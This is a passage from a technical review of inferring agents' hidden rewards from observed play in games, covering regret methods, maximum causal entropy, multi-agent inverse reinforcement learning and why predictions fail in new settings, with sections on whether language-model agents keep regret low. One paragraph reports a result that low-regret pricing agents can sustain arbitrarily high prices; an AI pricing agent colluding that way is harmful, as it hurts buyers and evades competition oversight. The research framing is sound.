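| Auctions, VCG | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Auctions, second-price rule | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Quantal regret was clearly the best of the three methods, and it remained the best for a wide range of λ. In the auctions, minimising relative regret, as in the Bing study, gave errors of 7.15 under VCG and 11.06 under the second-price rule, which was worse than minimising plain regret.

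The regret methods allowed values from 1 to 60 coins. Ignoring the data and guessing the midpoint, 30.5, for every player would have given an error of 8.8. Under the second-price rule, both equilibrium methods did worse, and least regret did only slightly better. Quantal regret did much better, but part of its advantage may come from averaging, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle of the range. That helps when the true values are near the middle, as they were here.

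Least regret can also be more accurate than quantal regret. In half of the laboratory games, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. When Nisan and Noti used this fact to combine the evidence from both players, the error was 1.66 for least regret and 1.94 for quantal regret. Averaging presumably helped less because there was more information about each unknown.

### Is regret the right way to model mistakes?

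Equilibrium and perfect regret minimisation are easy methods to beat, since people make mistakes. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared quantal regret with four models that psychologists and economists designed for human players, using the same 108 sessions. One was quantal response equilibrium. The other three work as follows:

- In action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls a few of the opponent's past actions and responds optimally to those.
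- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls a few payoffs from each of their own actions and picks the action with the highest total.
- In impulse-balance equilibrium, players feel drawn towards the action that would have paid more, with losses counted twice, and the pulls in each direction cancel out.

Noti solved each model backwards to find the hidden payoff that best explained the observed frequencies.

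| Method | Typical error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

Quantal regret had the lowest root mean square error, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four behavioural models, impulse balance. The behavioural models were more often close to the truth than quantal regret, but they were also more often far off, and root mean square error gives large errors more weight.

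Both the behavioural models and quantal regret benefited from information about the experiments. Where a behavioural model had a parameter to set, such as the number of actions a player recalls, Noti used the setting that best fitted these same experiments. An observer who doesn't know the payoffs couldn't find that setting. Quantal regret averaged over payoffs from 0 to 22, which were the lowest and highest payoffs in the games. When Noti tried ranges of up to 40, all the errors grew, but quantal regret kept its lead.

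I think regret describes these players' mistakes about as well as the best behavioural models do, and it is easier to apply elsewhere. The same formula works for auctions, whereas each behavioural model needs a new derivation. However, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Trying 100 values for one reward weight is easy, but trying 100 values for each of four weights would mean testing 100 million combinations.

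These tests measure how well the methods recover values, not how well they predict behaviour in a new setting. For prediction, Hartline cites a 2021 study by Noti and Syrgkanis of online advertising auctions. Their learning-based method was better than classical econometric methods at predicting how bidders would respond to changes such as a shift in supply.

### Players who look further ahead

Regret is calculated as if the other players would have acted the same way whatever the agent did. Nisan and Noti warn that this assumption fails when the threat of punishment keeps players cooperating. Suppose two people repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess. If only one confesses, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both stay silent every time, because each knows that the other would respond to a confession by confessing from then on.

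In hindsight, each player could apparently have earned 4 per round by always confessing, so the regret is 1. In reality, confessing would have earned 4 once and 1 in each later round. An observer who assumes low regret and doesn't know the payoff for confessing alone would conclude that it is at most about 3. This estimate is too low because the players avoid betrayal for its consequences, not for lack of an immediate gain.

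Low regret doesn't rule out collusion either. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that, in a model of two competing sellers, agents with no fixed-action regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices. Agents with no swap regret learn to avoid actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do, if the difference in reward isn't too small. Swap regret is therefore more informative than fixed-action regret for a regulator who wants to know whether pricing software competes. Hartline describes a method for estimating a seller's swap regret from its prices.

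### Do language models keep their regret low?

An observer could use the same methods to infer the goals of AI agents that bid and set prices for people, provided the agents keep their regret low. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models do so, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, they showed the model the reward or loss that every action would have brought in earlier rounds, and the model then chose probabilities for its next action. The instructions didn't mention regret or explain how to use the history.

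In repeated games between copies of the models, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in most cases, so that the average fell towards zero. The games included six standard types of two-player game and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. GPT-4's regret was often lower than that of two standard no-regret algorithms. When Park and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, the models described adding up or averaging past results and then randomising, which is roughly what those algorithms do.

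Average regret could decline slowly, however. In one set of 500-round tests without an opponent, GPT-4o saw only the running total for each action. When the losses were random, its total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85. At that rate, playing ten times as long lowers the average regret by only 29%. For one of the standard algorithms, the power was 0.6, so playing ten times as long lowers the average regret by 60%.

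Park and colleagues also found two simple cases where GPT-4 failed. In one, the better of two actions alternated, with some random noise. GPT-4 had done well on a similar sequence without noise because it recognised the pattern. In the other, the action to which GPT-4 gave the higher probability always received the maximum loss, which penalises any player who commits firmly to one action. In both cases, there was no evidence that GPT-4's average regret was falling, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo did no better.

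The form of the prompt also mattered. On another difficult sequence, GPT-4 did better than every fixed action when it saw the full history, but had much more regret than the standard algorithms when it saw only a summary. Low regret therefore depends on the opponents and on what the model is shown, as well as on the model itself, so an observer can't treat it as a fixed property of the model.

These models are several generations old. Park and colleagues say they didn't aim to settle whether language models are no-regret learners. They measured only fixed-action regret, so the results don't show that play approached a correlated equilibrium. They also trained small models directly to minimise regret, and these avoided both of GPT-4's failures. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this kind of training to swap regret.

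More capable agents may not have less regret. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that infer their opponents' strategies from past play and plan several rounds ahead. Kang proves that, under conditions that exclude games such as rock-paper-scissors, these agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In simulations with the open model Qwen 3.5-27B, agents that planned ahead could sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards, while agents that thought only one round ahead generally could not. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, and it has high regret in every round. An observer who assumes that agents have low regret could therefore misinterpret the behavior of those that reason best.

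## What changes when the game unfolds over many steps?

Drivers usually take a turn, see what traffic lies ahead, and then decide on the next one. A Markov game describes this kind of play, in which each joint action affects the next state. Predicting it is harder than predicting a one-shot game because the observer has to base each predicted action only on what the agents knew at the time, and may also need to know what they would have done in states that never came up.

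### What the agents know when they act

Suppose a driver chooses between a main road that always takes 12 minutes and a shortcut over a drawbridge. The shortcut takes 10 minutes if the bridge is down and 20 if it is up. Both are equally likely, so the shortcut averages 15 minutes. The driver learns whether the bridge is up only on reaching it. The weight on time is −0.5 per minute.

In the taxi model, the probability of a complete trip grows exponentially with its reward. When the model is extended to random outcomes, this exponential is also multiplied by the probability of each outcome. The shortcut then has a total weight of $\tfrac12 e^{-5} + \tfrac12 e^{-10} \approx 0.0034$ and the main road has $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$, so the driver takes the shortcut on 58% of trips, even though it is three minutes slower on average. The calculation also implies that the bridge is down on 99% of those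 trips, as if the driver could choose the bridge's position as well as the road.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, correct this by changing which entropy the observer maximises. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty about each action given only the states and actions up to that point:

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_t H(a_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

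If the driver takes the shortcut half of the time, the causal entropy is 1 bit. The joint entropy of actions and states is 1.5 bits, because the bridge adds a coin toss on half of the trips. An observer who knew nothing about rewards and maximised joint entropy would give the shortcut a probability of two thirds, only because the bridge is unpredictable. Conditioning on all the states, including later ones, is no better, because the driver's later position reveals which road they took and the entropy is then zero.

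Maximising causal entropy while matching the observed average features leads to a calculation that starts at the last step and works backwards:

$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

Here $Q$ averages over the possible next states, weighted by their actual probabilities. In the example, the shortcut has a $Q$ of −7.5 and the main road −6, so the driver takes the shortcut 18% of the time. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum gives the standard planning method for a perfectly rational agent. The worst-case guarantee for log loss still holds, as long as the observer also predicts each action using only what has happened so far.

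### An equilibrium in every state

In their 2011 paper on Markov games, Ziebart and colleagues combine causal entropy with correlated equilibrium. They assume the observer knows every agent's rewards but not which equilibrium the agents will play.

The equilibrium condition now has to hold at every step and in every state. When the joint strategy recommends an action to an agent, switching to another action must not raise the agent's expected total reward from then on. The condition applies even in states that the agents never reach if they follow the strategy. Otherwise, a prediction could have Bob keep Ann off a road by threatening a crash that he would avoid if she came.

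These conditions are awkward to compute with, because the gain from an action today depends on what everyone does later, and both are unknown. One way around this is to treat the probability of every whole sequence as a separate unknown. With three agents, two actions each, two states and ten steps, that makes about 1.1 trillion unknowns. Working backwards is far cheaper:

1. At the last step, each state is an ordinary one-shot game, so find its maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium.
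2. Record how much reward each agent can expect from each state, and how much entropy.
3. Go back one step, add the expected later rewards to the payoffs and the expected later entropy to the quantity being maximised, and solve again.

The same game now takes 20 small problems with eight probabilities each. The solution in each state is

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big( E(s,a) - \sum_i \sum_{b \neq a_i} \mu_i(s, a_i \to b)\; g_i(s, b, a) \Big).$$

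This formula differs from Ortiz and colleagues' formula for one-shot games in two ways. The gains $g_i$ include later rewards, and $E(s,a)$, the entropy expected after joint action $a$, makes actions more likely if they lead to less predictable play.

Ziebart and colleagues' claim that this prediction has the lowest worst-case log loss over all correlated equilibria of the Markov game seems too strong. Suppose Ann can either take a reward of 3 and stop, or go on to play Chicken with Bob, where the reward for going first is 4. The backward calculation predicts coin tosses in Chicken, which give her an average reward of 2, so it predicts that she always stops. But in another equilibrium, Ann plays on and Bob gives way to her. The prediction gives zero probability to Ann playing on, so its log loss in that equilibrium is infinite. The argument for the guarantee works one step at a time, with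 later play fixed as predicted, so it fails when the agents may settle on a different equilibrium later.

This problem did not show up in the paper's experiment, which used random games with two states and two actions per agent. For each of 100 three-agent and 100 four-agent games, Ziebart and colleagues computed seven equilibria over ten steps and used each one to predict the first joint action under the other six. The table shows the average log loss in bits and how often the prediction had ruled out the outcome that occurred.

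| Equilibrium used as the prediction | Loss, 3 agents | Ruled out | Loss, 4 agents | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | 1.97 | 0.0% | 3.48 | 0.0% |
| Highest total reward | 2.58 | 14.7% | 5.64 | 17.6% |
| Highest reward for agent 1 | 2.54 | 12.4% | 5.42 | 14.8% |
| Highest reward for agent 2 | 2.83 | 11.2% | 5.93 | 16.6% |
| Lowest reward for agent 1 | 2.63 | 0.0% | 4.34 | 0.0% |
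| Lowest reward for agent 2 | 2.52 | 0.1% | 4.18 | 0.0% |
| Largest lead of agent 1 over agent 2 | 2.66 | 3.2% | 5.36 | 6.9% |

The losses exclude outcomes to which a prediction gave zero probability, because these would make the loss infinite. The table therefore understates the losses of the other six equilibria. Even so, maximum causal entropy had the lowest average loss in both settings. A uniform guess would lose 3 bits with three agents and 4 with four. Assuming equilibrium therefore reduced maximum causal entropy's loss by about one bit with three agents and half a bit with four, but it gave no reduction in the original game of Chicken. With four agents, the other six equilibria all did worse than the uniform guess.

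Another method could still predict better than maximum causal entropy when its assumption was nearly right. With three agents, using the equilibrium with the highest reward for agent 1 to predict the equilibrium that gave agent 1 its largest lead had a loss of 1.80 bits, against 1.97 for maximum causal entropy. The test is also weak evidence about real agents, because all the behaviour to be predicted came from equilibria that maximise or minimise some measure of reward.

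### Inferring rewards from sequences of play

The 2011 paper left unknown rewards to future work, but Ziebart and colleagues had already tried a simpler version of the problem in 2010. Three agents took turns moving on a four-by-four grid. Each had a hidden reward between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others, so some agents chased and others fled. To be left alone, a fleeing agent sometimes helped its pursuer corner a more attractive target.

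The method fits one agent's weights while holding the others' behaviour at its current estimate, then moves on to the next agent, cycling through them repeatedly. This avoids the shared reward or non-convex search that fitting all the agents at once would have required, but it may end at a poor solution. Across six versions of the game, with five training sequences of 40 moves each, the method consistently predicted actions better than the formula that is too optimistic about chance.

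*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extended maximum-entropy methods to games with too many states to list. It starts from a new kind of equilibrium, defined by a process in which the agents take turns revising their actions, each applying the logit formula to the others' current actions. The frequencies of the joint actions eventually settle down, and these settled frequencies are the equilibrium. In Chicken with a rationality parameter of 1, a driver stays 27% of the time if the other is staying and 73% of the time if the other is swerving. In the long run, each driver stays while the other swerves 37% of the time, both stay and crash 13% of the time, and both swerve 13% of the time.

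Unlike in quantal response equilibrium, agents in Yu and colleagues' equilibrium respond to each other's actual actions, so their choices can be correlated even without a signal. For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues build this equilibrium backwards from the last step, as with causal entropy.

The long-run frequencies usually have no simple formula, which makes it hard to find the rewards that best explain the data. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise the pseudolikelihood, which multiplies together each agent's probability given what the others did. For the outcome in Chicken where Ann goes first, the pseudolikelihood is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53, while the true probability is 0.37. Yet with enough data from the assumed equilibrium, maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same weights as maximising the true probability.

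The shortcut depends heavily on the agents reacting to one another. In Chicken, it estimates the weight on safety as the log odds of swerving when the other driver stays, and the weight on ground as the log odds of staying when the other driver swerves. When drivers obey a traffic light, exactly one of them swerves each time, so both estimates grow without limit, whatever the drivers want.

In large games, even this product is too hard to compute exactly, so the method trains two neural networks per agent against each other. One imitates the agent. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrations and not from the imitator:

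$$D_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_i} + q_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the imitator gives to the action. As the imitator improves, $D_i$ approaches 1/2 everywhere. In an earlier method, MA-GAIL, nothing about the reward is left at that point. Here $f_i$ still shows which actions are better.

But $f_i$ mixes the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Yu and colleagues separate the two by writing $f_i$ as $g_i(s,a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and using $g_i$ as the reward. The terms in $h_i$ absorb changes to the reward that do not affect behaviour.

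Yu and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents that moved around a plane, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the demonstrators scored −43.2, the new method −47.5, MA-GAIL −52.8 and random behaviour −391.3. The rewards learned by the new method had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, against 0.56 for MA-GAIL. In a task where one agent had to guide another, the new method scored −12.7 and MA-GAIL −12.8, but their correlations were 0.85 and 0.61. These correlations were measured in the games where the agents had learned, so they don't measure how well the rewards would work elsewhere.

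### Continuous motion

Cars and pedestrians don't move from square to square. Researchers had already used maximum-entropy models to forecast the paths of pedestrians and to steer robots among them when Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out theory for several players with continuous positions and controls. In their method, the probability of a whole path grows exponentially with its reward, and the observer must know how the players interact:

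- If the players cooperate, the method fits one reward, the sum of theirs.
- If each player commits to a plan at the start, it fits each player's reward separately.
- If the players react to the current state, it first estimates how the others react, treats those reactions as part of the surroundings, and then fits each player as a single agent.

In the simulated test, two players tilted a beam to control a rolling ball. The first cared mainly about the ball's position, with a weight of 20, and the second about the beam's angle, with a weight of 10. When the players committed to plans, the method estimated these weights as 19.7 and 9.97.

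When the players cooperated, the method gave each a weight of 10.1 on position, although the true weights were 20 and 1. Only the sum affects cooperative behaviour, so the data gave no basis for weighting one player more than the other. More surprisingly, the method estimated the combined weight on the angle as 1.2 instead of 11. Even so, the reconstructed motion never differed from the true motion by more than about 1% of its largest value. When the players reacted to the current state, the first player's estimated weight on the angle had the wrong sign, but the reconstructed motion was again nearly right.

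Inga and colleagues use "unbiased" to describe the expected costs of the predicted paths, not the weights. Their theorems assume that the sample averages are exact. Measurement noise about a tenth as large as the signal affected the three cases very differently. The largest error in the players' controls was 2% for cooperating players and 38% for players who reacted to the current state.

### When rewards depend on how often others visit

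Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, study games in which each player moves through its own set of states, and the others affect only its reward. The list of player $i$'s rewards, one for each state and action, is

$$R_i = b_i + \sum_j C_{ij}\, y_j,$$

where $y_j$ lists how often player $j$ takes each action in each state, $b_i$ is the part that doesn't depend on anyone's behaviour, and the matrix $C_{ij}$ describes player $j$'s influence. In a soft-Bellman equilibrium, every player follows the causal entropy recursion, given the rewards that everyone's behaviour produces.

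Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if each $C_{ii}$ is negative semidefinite, which roughly means that using an action more never makes it more rewarding. The equilibrium is unique if the matrix of all the influences plus its transpose is also negative semidefinite. Congestion satisfies this second condition when every driver on a road slows all the others equally. Chicken doesn't, as expected, since quantal response can have three equilibria in that game.

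To infer $b$ and $C$, the method computes the equilibrium for its current estimates, calculates how a small change in each parameter would move that equilibrium, and adjusts the parameters to bring it closer to the observed frequencies. The test used two predators and one prey on a five-by-five grid, with 100 recorded sequences of six steps. The squared error in the frequencies fell below 1, while a version that ignored the players' influence on one another ended with an error above 590 on average.

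Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the influence matters, but the influence can't be the whole explanation. At any equilibrium, $b_i + \sum_j C_{ij} y_j$ is one number for each state and action. The simpler version could use those numbers as its $b_i$ and produce the same behaviour, unless the experiment restricted $b$. Its large error therefore probably comes from such a restriction or from a search that stopped too early. The influence terms should matter when the game changes and the other players behave differently, but the experiment didn't test this.

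### Perfect imitation with high regret

An observer can also skip the rewards and copy the behaviour. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) considers a coordinator, such as a navigation app, that learns to recommend actions from the recommendations of an expert, such as an earlier version of the app. Let $\sigma_E$ be the demonstrated joint strategy and $\sigma$ the learned one, let $J_i$ be agent $i$'s expected total reward, and let $R$ be the regret. The paper compares two measures of success:

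$$\text{value gap} = \max_i \big( J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma) \big), \qquad \text{regret gap} = R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E).$$

If every driver obeys the app, only the value gap matters. If drivers may ignore its advice, the regret gap matters too, because it measures how much more tempting the new app makes it to ignore the advice.

With a single agent, the two gaps are equal, because less regret then simply means more reward. With several agents, write $J_i(\sigma, \phi)$ for what agent $i$ gets by using deviation $\phi$ while the others obey. The gain from deviating splits into three parts:

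$$J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma) = \big[J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)\big] + \big[J_i(\sigma_E,\phi) - J_i(\sigma_E)\big] + \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

The middle bracket is the agent's gain from deviating under the expert, and the last is its value gap. Good imitation makes the last bracket small, but the first can still be large because it depends on what each coordinator would recommend in states that agents reach only by deviating.

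The paper's counterexample has two agents with the same reward and three actions, called *a*, *b* and *c* here. At the start, the expert tells both agents to play *a*, which leads to zero reward for the rest of the game. If the first agent plays *b* instead, they reach a state that never appears in the demonstrations. From there, they can reach a path that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but only if the first agent plays *b* and the second plays *a*.

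| State | Expert recommends | Copy recommends | If the first agent plays *b* in the side state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *a*, *a* | *a*, *a* | – |
| Side state | *c*, *c* | *a*, *a* | Low road with the expert, high road with the copy |
| Every later state | Same as the copy | Same as the expert | – |

If both agents obey, the copy visits the same states as the expert, takes the same actions and earns the same reward under any reward function. But under the copy, the first agent can play *b* twice and reach the high road. In a game of $H$ steps, this gains $H - 2$, while the same deviation gains nothing under the expert. With 100 steps, the regret gap is 98 and the value gap is zero. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because none of them would contain the side state.

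Both agents benefit from the deviation in this example, but in traffic a deviation can harm someone else. Suppose an app always sends Ann along the main road. If she took a side street, she would meet Bob at a narrow bridge, where the original app would direct Bob to go first. The copy was made without any examples of this meeting, so it may direct Bob to give way. If it does, Ann gains by taking the side street every day, at Bob's expense.

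The missing states also matter for MaxEnt ICE. In a one-shot game, the observer can calculate from the record how each deviation would have changed the features, but in a Markov game, a deviation can lead to states where the observer has no record of what the others would do.

Conversely, if the learned and demonstrated strategies have equal regret under every possible reward function, and agents may use any deviation, then the value gap is also zero. Suppose the reward is −1 for one joint action in one state and 0 otherwise. An agent can always avoid the penalty by deviating, so the regret equals the expected number of times the penalty occurs. If regret is equal for every such reward, the two strategies must take each joint action in each state equally often.

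By the same argument, strong rationality, which only forbids higher regret, fully determines the agents' visible behavior if the observer uses a separate feature for every state and joint action. Equal regret under the true reward alone does not determine that behavior, as the coin tosses and the three-way signal in Chicken showed.

### Learning about unvisited states

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* offers two remedies. Both assume that mistakes are recoverable, meaning that one wrong joint action changes an agent's expected total reward by at most some amount $u$.

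The first remedy requires demonstrations that spend at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time in every state. Ordinary imitation with an average error of $\varepsilon$ then has a regret gap of at most about $\varepsilon u H / \beta$, and examples show that the gap can be this large. The bound divides by $\beta$ because an imitator can be accurate overall while making all its mistakes in one rare state, and a deviating agent may go to that state every time. If the rarest state takes up a thousandth of the time, the bound is a thousand times larger than $\varepsilon u H$, and in long games $\beta$ can be far smaller than that.

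Letting the learner practise in a simulator doesn't improve this bound. This is another difference from the single-agent case, where practice makes the value gap grow linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically.

An algorithm called MALICE removes the division by $\beta$. It simulates each possible deviation from the current copy and records which states the agents reach. It then gives demonstrations from those states more weight and trains the copy to reduce its error under the worst deviation. The regret gap is then at most about $\varepsilon u H$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the reweighted error. Making that error small still requires enough demonstrations from each rare state.

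The second remedy, called BLADES, needs no coverage but requires an expert who can answer questions. It also simulates each deviation, asks the expert what to recommend in the states that come up, and adds the answers to the training data. The bound is again about $\varepsilon u H$. In the counterexample, a single question about the side state would be enough. Querying the expert is realistic if the expert is an older version of the app that still runs, but not if the data are recordings of past traffic.

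Neither algorithm is practical as it stands, because both go through every deviation. A deviation can replace each recommended action in each state with any other action. In a ten-step version of the counterexample, with 19 states and three actions, each agent has $3^{57}$ deviations, which is more than $10^{27}$. A user would have to limit the algorithms to a smaller set of deviations, and the guarantee would then cover only that set. The paper leaves practical versions to future work and reports no experiments.

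Knowing the rewards can partly replace the missing data. An observer who knew that the high road gives a reward of 1 could require an equilibrium in every state, as Ziebart and colleagues do. This would rule out the copy, because the first agent gains by playing *b* in the side state. If the observer has to infer the rewards, this works only when the data reveal the weights of the features that matter in the unvisited states. Demonstrations that never leave the low road may give no information about a feature that only the high road has.

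## When do predictions fail in a new setting?

A prediction can fail in a new game even if the observer knows everything about behaviour in the old one. The agents may settle on a new convention, care about something that nobody measured, make different mistakes, or react to the prediction itself. More data about the old game may fill gaps in what the observer has seen, but it doesn't rule out these failures.

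### Which convention will the agents adopt?

In a town with narrow bridges, two drivers who meet on a bridge play Chicken, and the one coming from the north always goes first. The city then opens a bridge that runs from east to west. The drivers would have zero regret whether the one from the east or the one from the west always went first, and the old data give no reason to expect one rule more than the other.

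If all drivers share the same reward weights, MaxEnt ICE must give the two rules equal probability. Swapping east and west changes neither the new game nor the constraints, so the mirror image of any valid prediction is also valid. An equal mixture of the two is valid too, and it has more entropy than either unless they are identical. The maximum-entropy prediction is therefore its own mirror image, and it gives "east goes first" a probability of at most 1/2. If the drivers always follow that rule, the log loss is at least 1 bit.

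With ten such bridges, the loss is at least 10 bits. An observer who expected the same rule at all ten bridges, without knowing which rule, would lose only 1 bit.

The simulated drivers in the routing test had a convention of this kind, because they played an equilibrium with close to the highest total reward. Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn this behaviour exactly without extra constraints. Matching the drivers' average features helps in the observed game, but a new game has no observed averages to match.

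Assuming quantal response, as Freihaut and Ramponi suggest, doesn't settle the question either, because Chicken can still have three equilibria. Researchers can at least test for conventions directly. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends treating partners' conventions as a separate factor when testing game-playing AI systems. A test with unfamiliar teammates should distinguish a system that plays its part badly from one that plays well but follows a different convention.

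Tests of game theory on people often avoid the problem of choosing between conventions. In *Comparing theories of one-shot play out of treatment*, Külpmann and Kuzmics (2022) fitted several theories to existing data and used them to predict how other people would play other games. Most of the theories had some predictive power, and none was best everywhere. Nash equilibrium with an allowance for risk aversion was among the best in four of six groups. But each game had a unique prediction, in which the players randomise, so the players had no conventions to choose between.

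### Something nobody measured

Suppose Ann and Bob care about each other a little, so each driver's reward is their own payoff plus 40% of the other's. The observer doesn't know this and records only each driver's own payoff. Later, the city changes the crossing so that giving way means a longer wait, which lowers the payoff for giving way from 1 to 0.25.

| What happens to the driver | Own payoff, old crossing | Own payoff, new crossing | True reward, old crossing | True reward, new crossing |
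|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes first | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Gives way | 1 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 1.85 |
| Both swerve | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

At the old crossing, drivers who care about each other obey the traffic light, just as selfish drivers would. At the new crossing, going first makes the other driver wait so long that drivers who care about each other prefer to swerve whatever the other does, so both always swerve.

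The observer still sees a game of Chicken. When each driver's own payoff is the only feature and has a positive weight, the transfer program allows every correlated equilibrium between selfish drivers. In these equilibria, the probability that both drivers swerve is at most one in nine. The maximum-entropy equilibrium puts it at 8%, so the log loss is 3.6 bits, compared with 2 bits for a uniform guess. The program also gives no warning, because it can satisfy its constraints without slack.

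The observer would need to add the other driver's payoff as a feature and also have data from situations where that feature affects what drivers do. Drivers who obey the old light may give the other's payoff anywhere from −25% to 50% of the weight they give their own, but they always swerve at the new crossing only if that figure is above 36%.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) addresses this case by inferring each agent's altruism separately from its own reward. Wolff (2025) took a more direct approach and asked people in games with a shared good how much they would contribute, depending on what the others gave. The Nash equilibrium calculated from their answers predicted average behaviour in new data well, and predicted it even better when participants could see their partners' answers.

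Ordinary ways of choosing features can make the problem worse. In the hotel test, Waugh and colleagues had 63 features for each county and kept the 23 that most reduced the training error of a logistic model. This is sensible for predicting more of the same behaviour, but a feature that hardly varied in the old data can't reduce the error there, so it may be dropped even if it matters in a new setting. They also found that the regulatory features made no significant difference to predicting which chain would act. Those features might matter if a county introduced much stricter rules than any in the data.

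### Preferences or mistakes?

Any method that infers rewards also has to assume something about how agents turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this step the planner. If $R$ is the reward, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ the behaviour, then

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$. That alone can't rule out any reward, because a planner could ignore its reward and always produce $\pi$.

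Four explanations could account for why a driver always chooses the fastest road. The last column shows what each one implies the driver would do in a new town.

| The driver's reward | The driver's planner | Prediction in a new town |
|---|---|---|
| Short trips are good | Choose the best route | Fastest road |
| Long trips are good | Choose the worst route | Fastest road |
| Nothing matters | Follow a fixed habit | Depends on the habit |
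| Each turn the driver took is good in itself | Choose the best next turn | None, as the turns are new |

Preferring the simplest explanation would favour the last two rows of the table over a realistic account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour and adds only a short step to the program, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last two rows come close to this limit because a few lines of code can build them from a record of the behaviour. A realistic account, with separate descriptions of the person's goals and biases, contains more information and so needs a longer program.

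Simplicity doesn't favour the first row over the second either, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. This argument is only partly formal, because it depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" one that they can't define exactly.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the driver, because an app that mistook the second row for the truth would send the driver on long detours. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result which implies that whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward. Watching the driver in more towns may not help, because the first two rows agree in every town.

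Because of the same agreement, the ambiguity between those two rows doesn't harm predictions as long as the observer keeps each reward with its own planner. Predictions go wrong when the observer combines the reward from one explanation with the planner from another, or mistakes a preference for a habit.

The argument also applies to games. If the other agents' behaviour is fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so any combination of rewards fits any joint behaviour. The observer can also reverse each agent's reward and planner separately, if the agents respond to the others' actions and not to their rewards. With seven drivers, this gives 2^7 = 128 explanations of the same traffic.

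Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions from outside the data. MaxEnt ICE doesn't require the observer to choose a reward, but it still assumes that agents prefer less regret and that the factor κ limits their regret in a new game. Data from the old game can't confirm the second assumption.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

The standard models of choice are wrong in most applications. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate examine exactly which errors each model can have before it leads to the wrong reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward.

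This can happen with discounting. Suppose a hotel chain is indifferent between $1 million now and the profit from a hotel that pays off after 50 quarters. If the chain values money 5% less for each quarter it has to wait, that profit must be about $13 million. An observer who assumes 1% instead of 5% would infer only $1.7 million. Both figures explain the chain's choice equally well. But if a new rule lets the hotel pay off after 10 quarters, the hotel is worth $7.8 million to the chain today, while the observer thinks it is worth $1.5 million. The observer would wrongly predict that the chain prefers $3 million now to the hotel.

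With several agents, errors about one can affect what the observer infers about another. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer each agent's reward separately while treating the others as fixed. In a Markov game, this requires a model of how the others behave. If that model's probabilities are wrong by at most $c$ for each of $N$ agents, the additional error in an agent's total reward is at most

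$$\frac{2\, r_{\max} N c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and γ is the discount on later rewards. For seven drivers, an error of 1% and γ = 0.9, the bound is 14 times $r_{\max}$. No agent can earn more than 10 times $r_{\max}$ in total, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the actual error may be much smaller.

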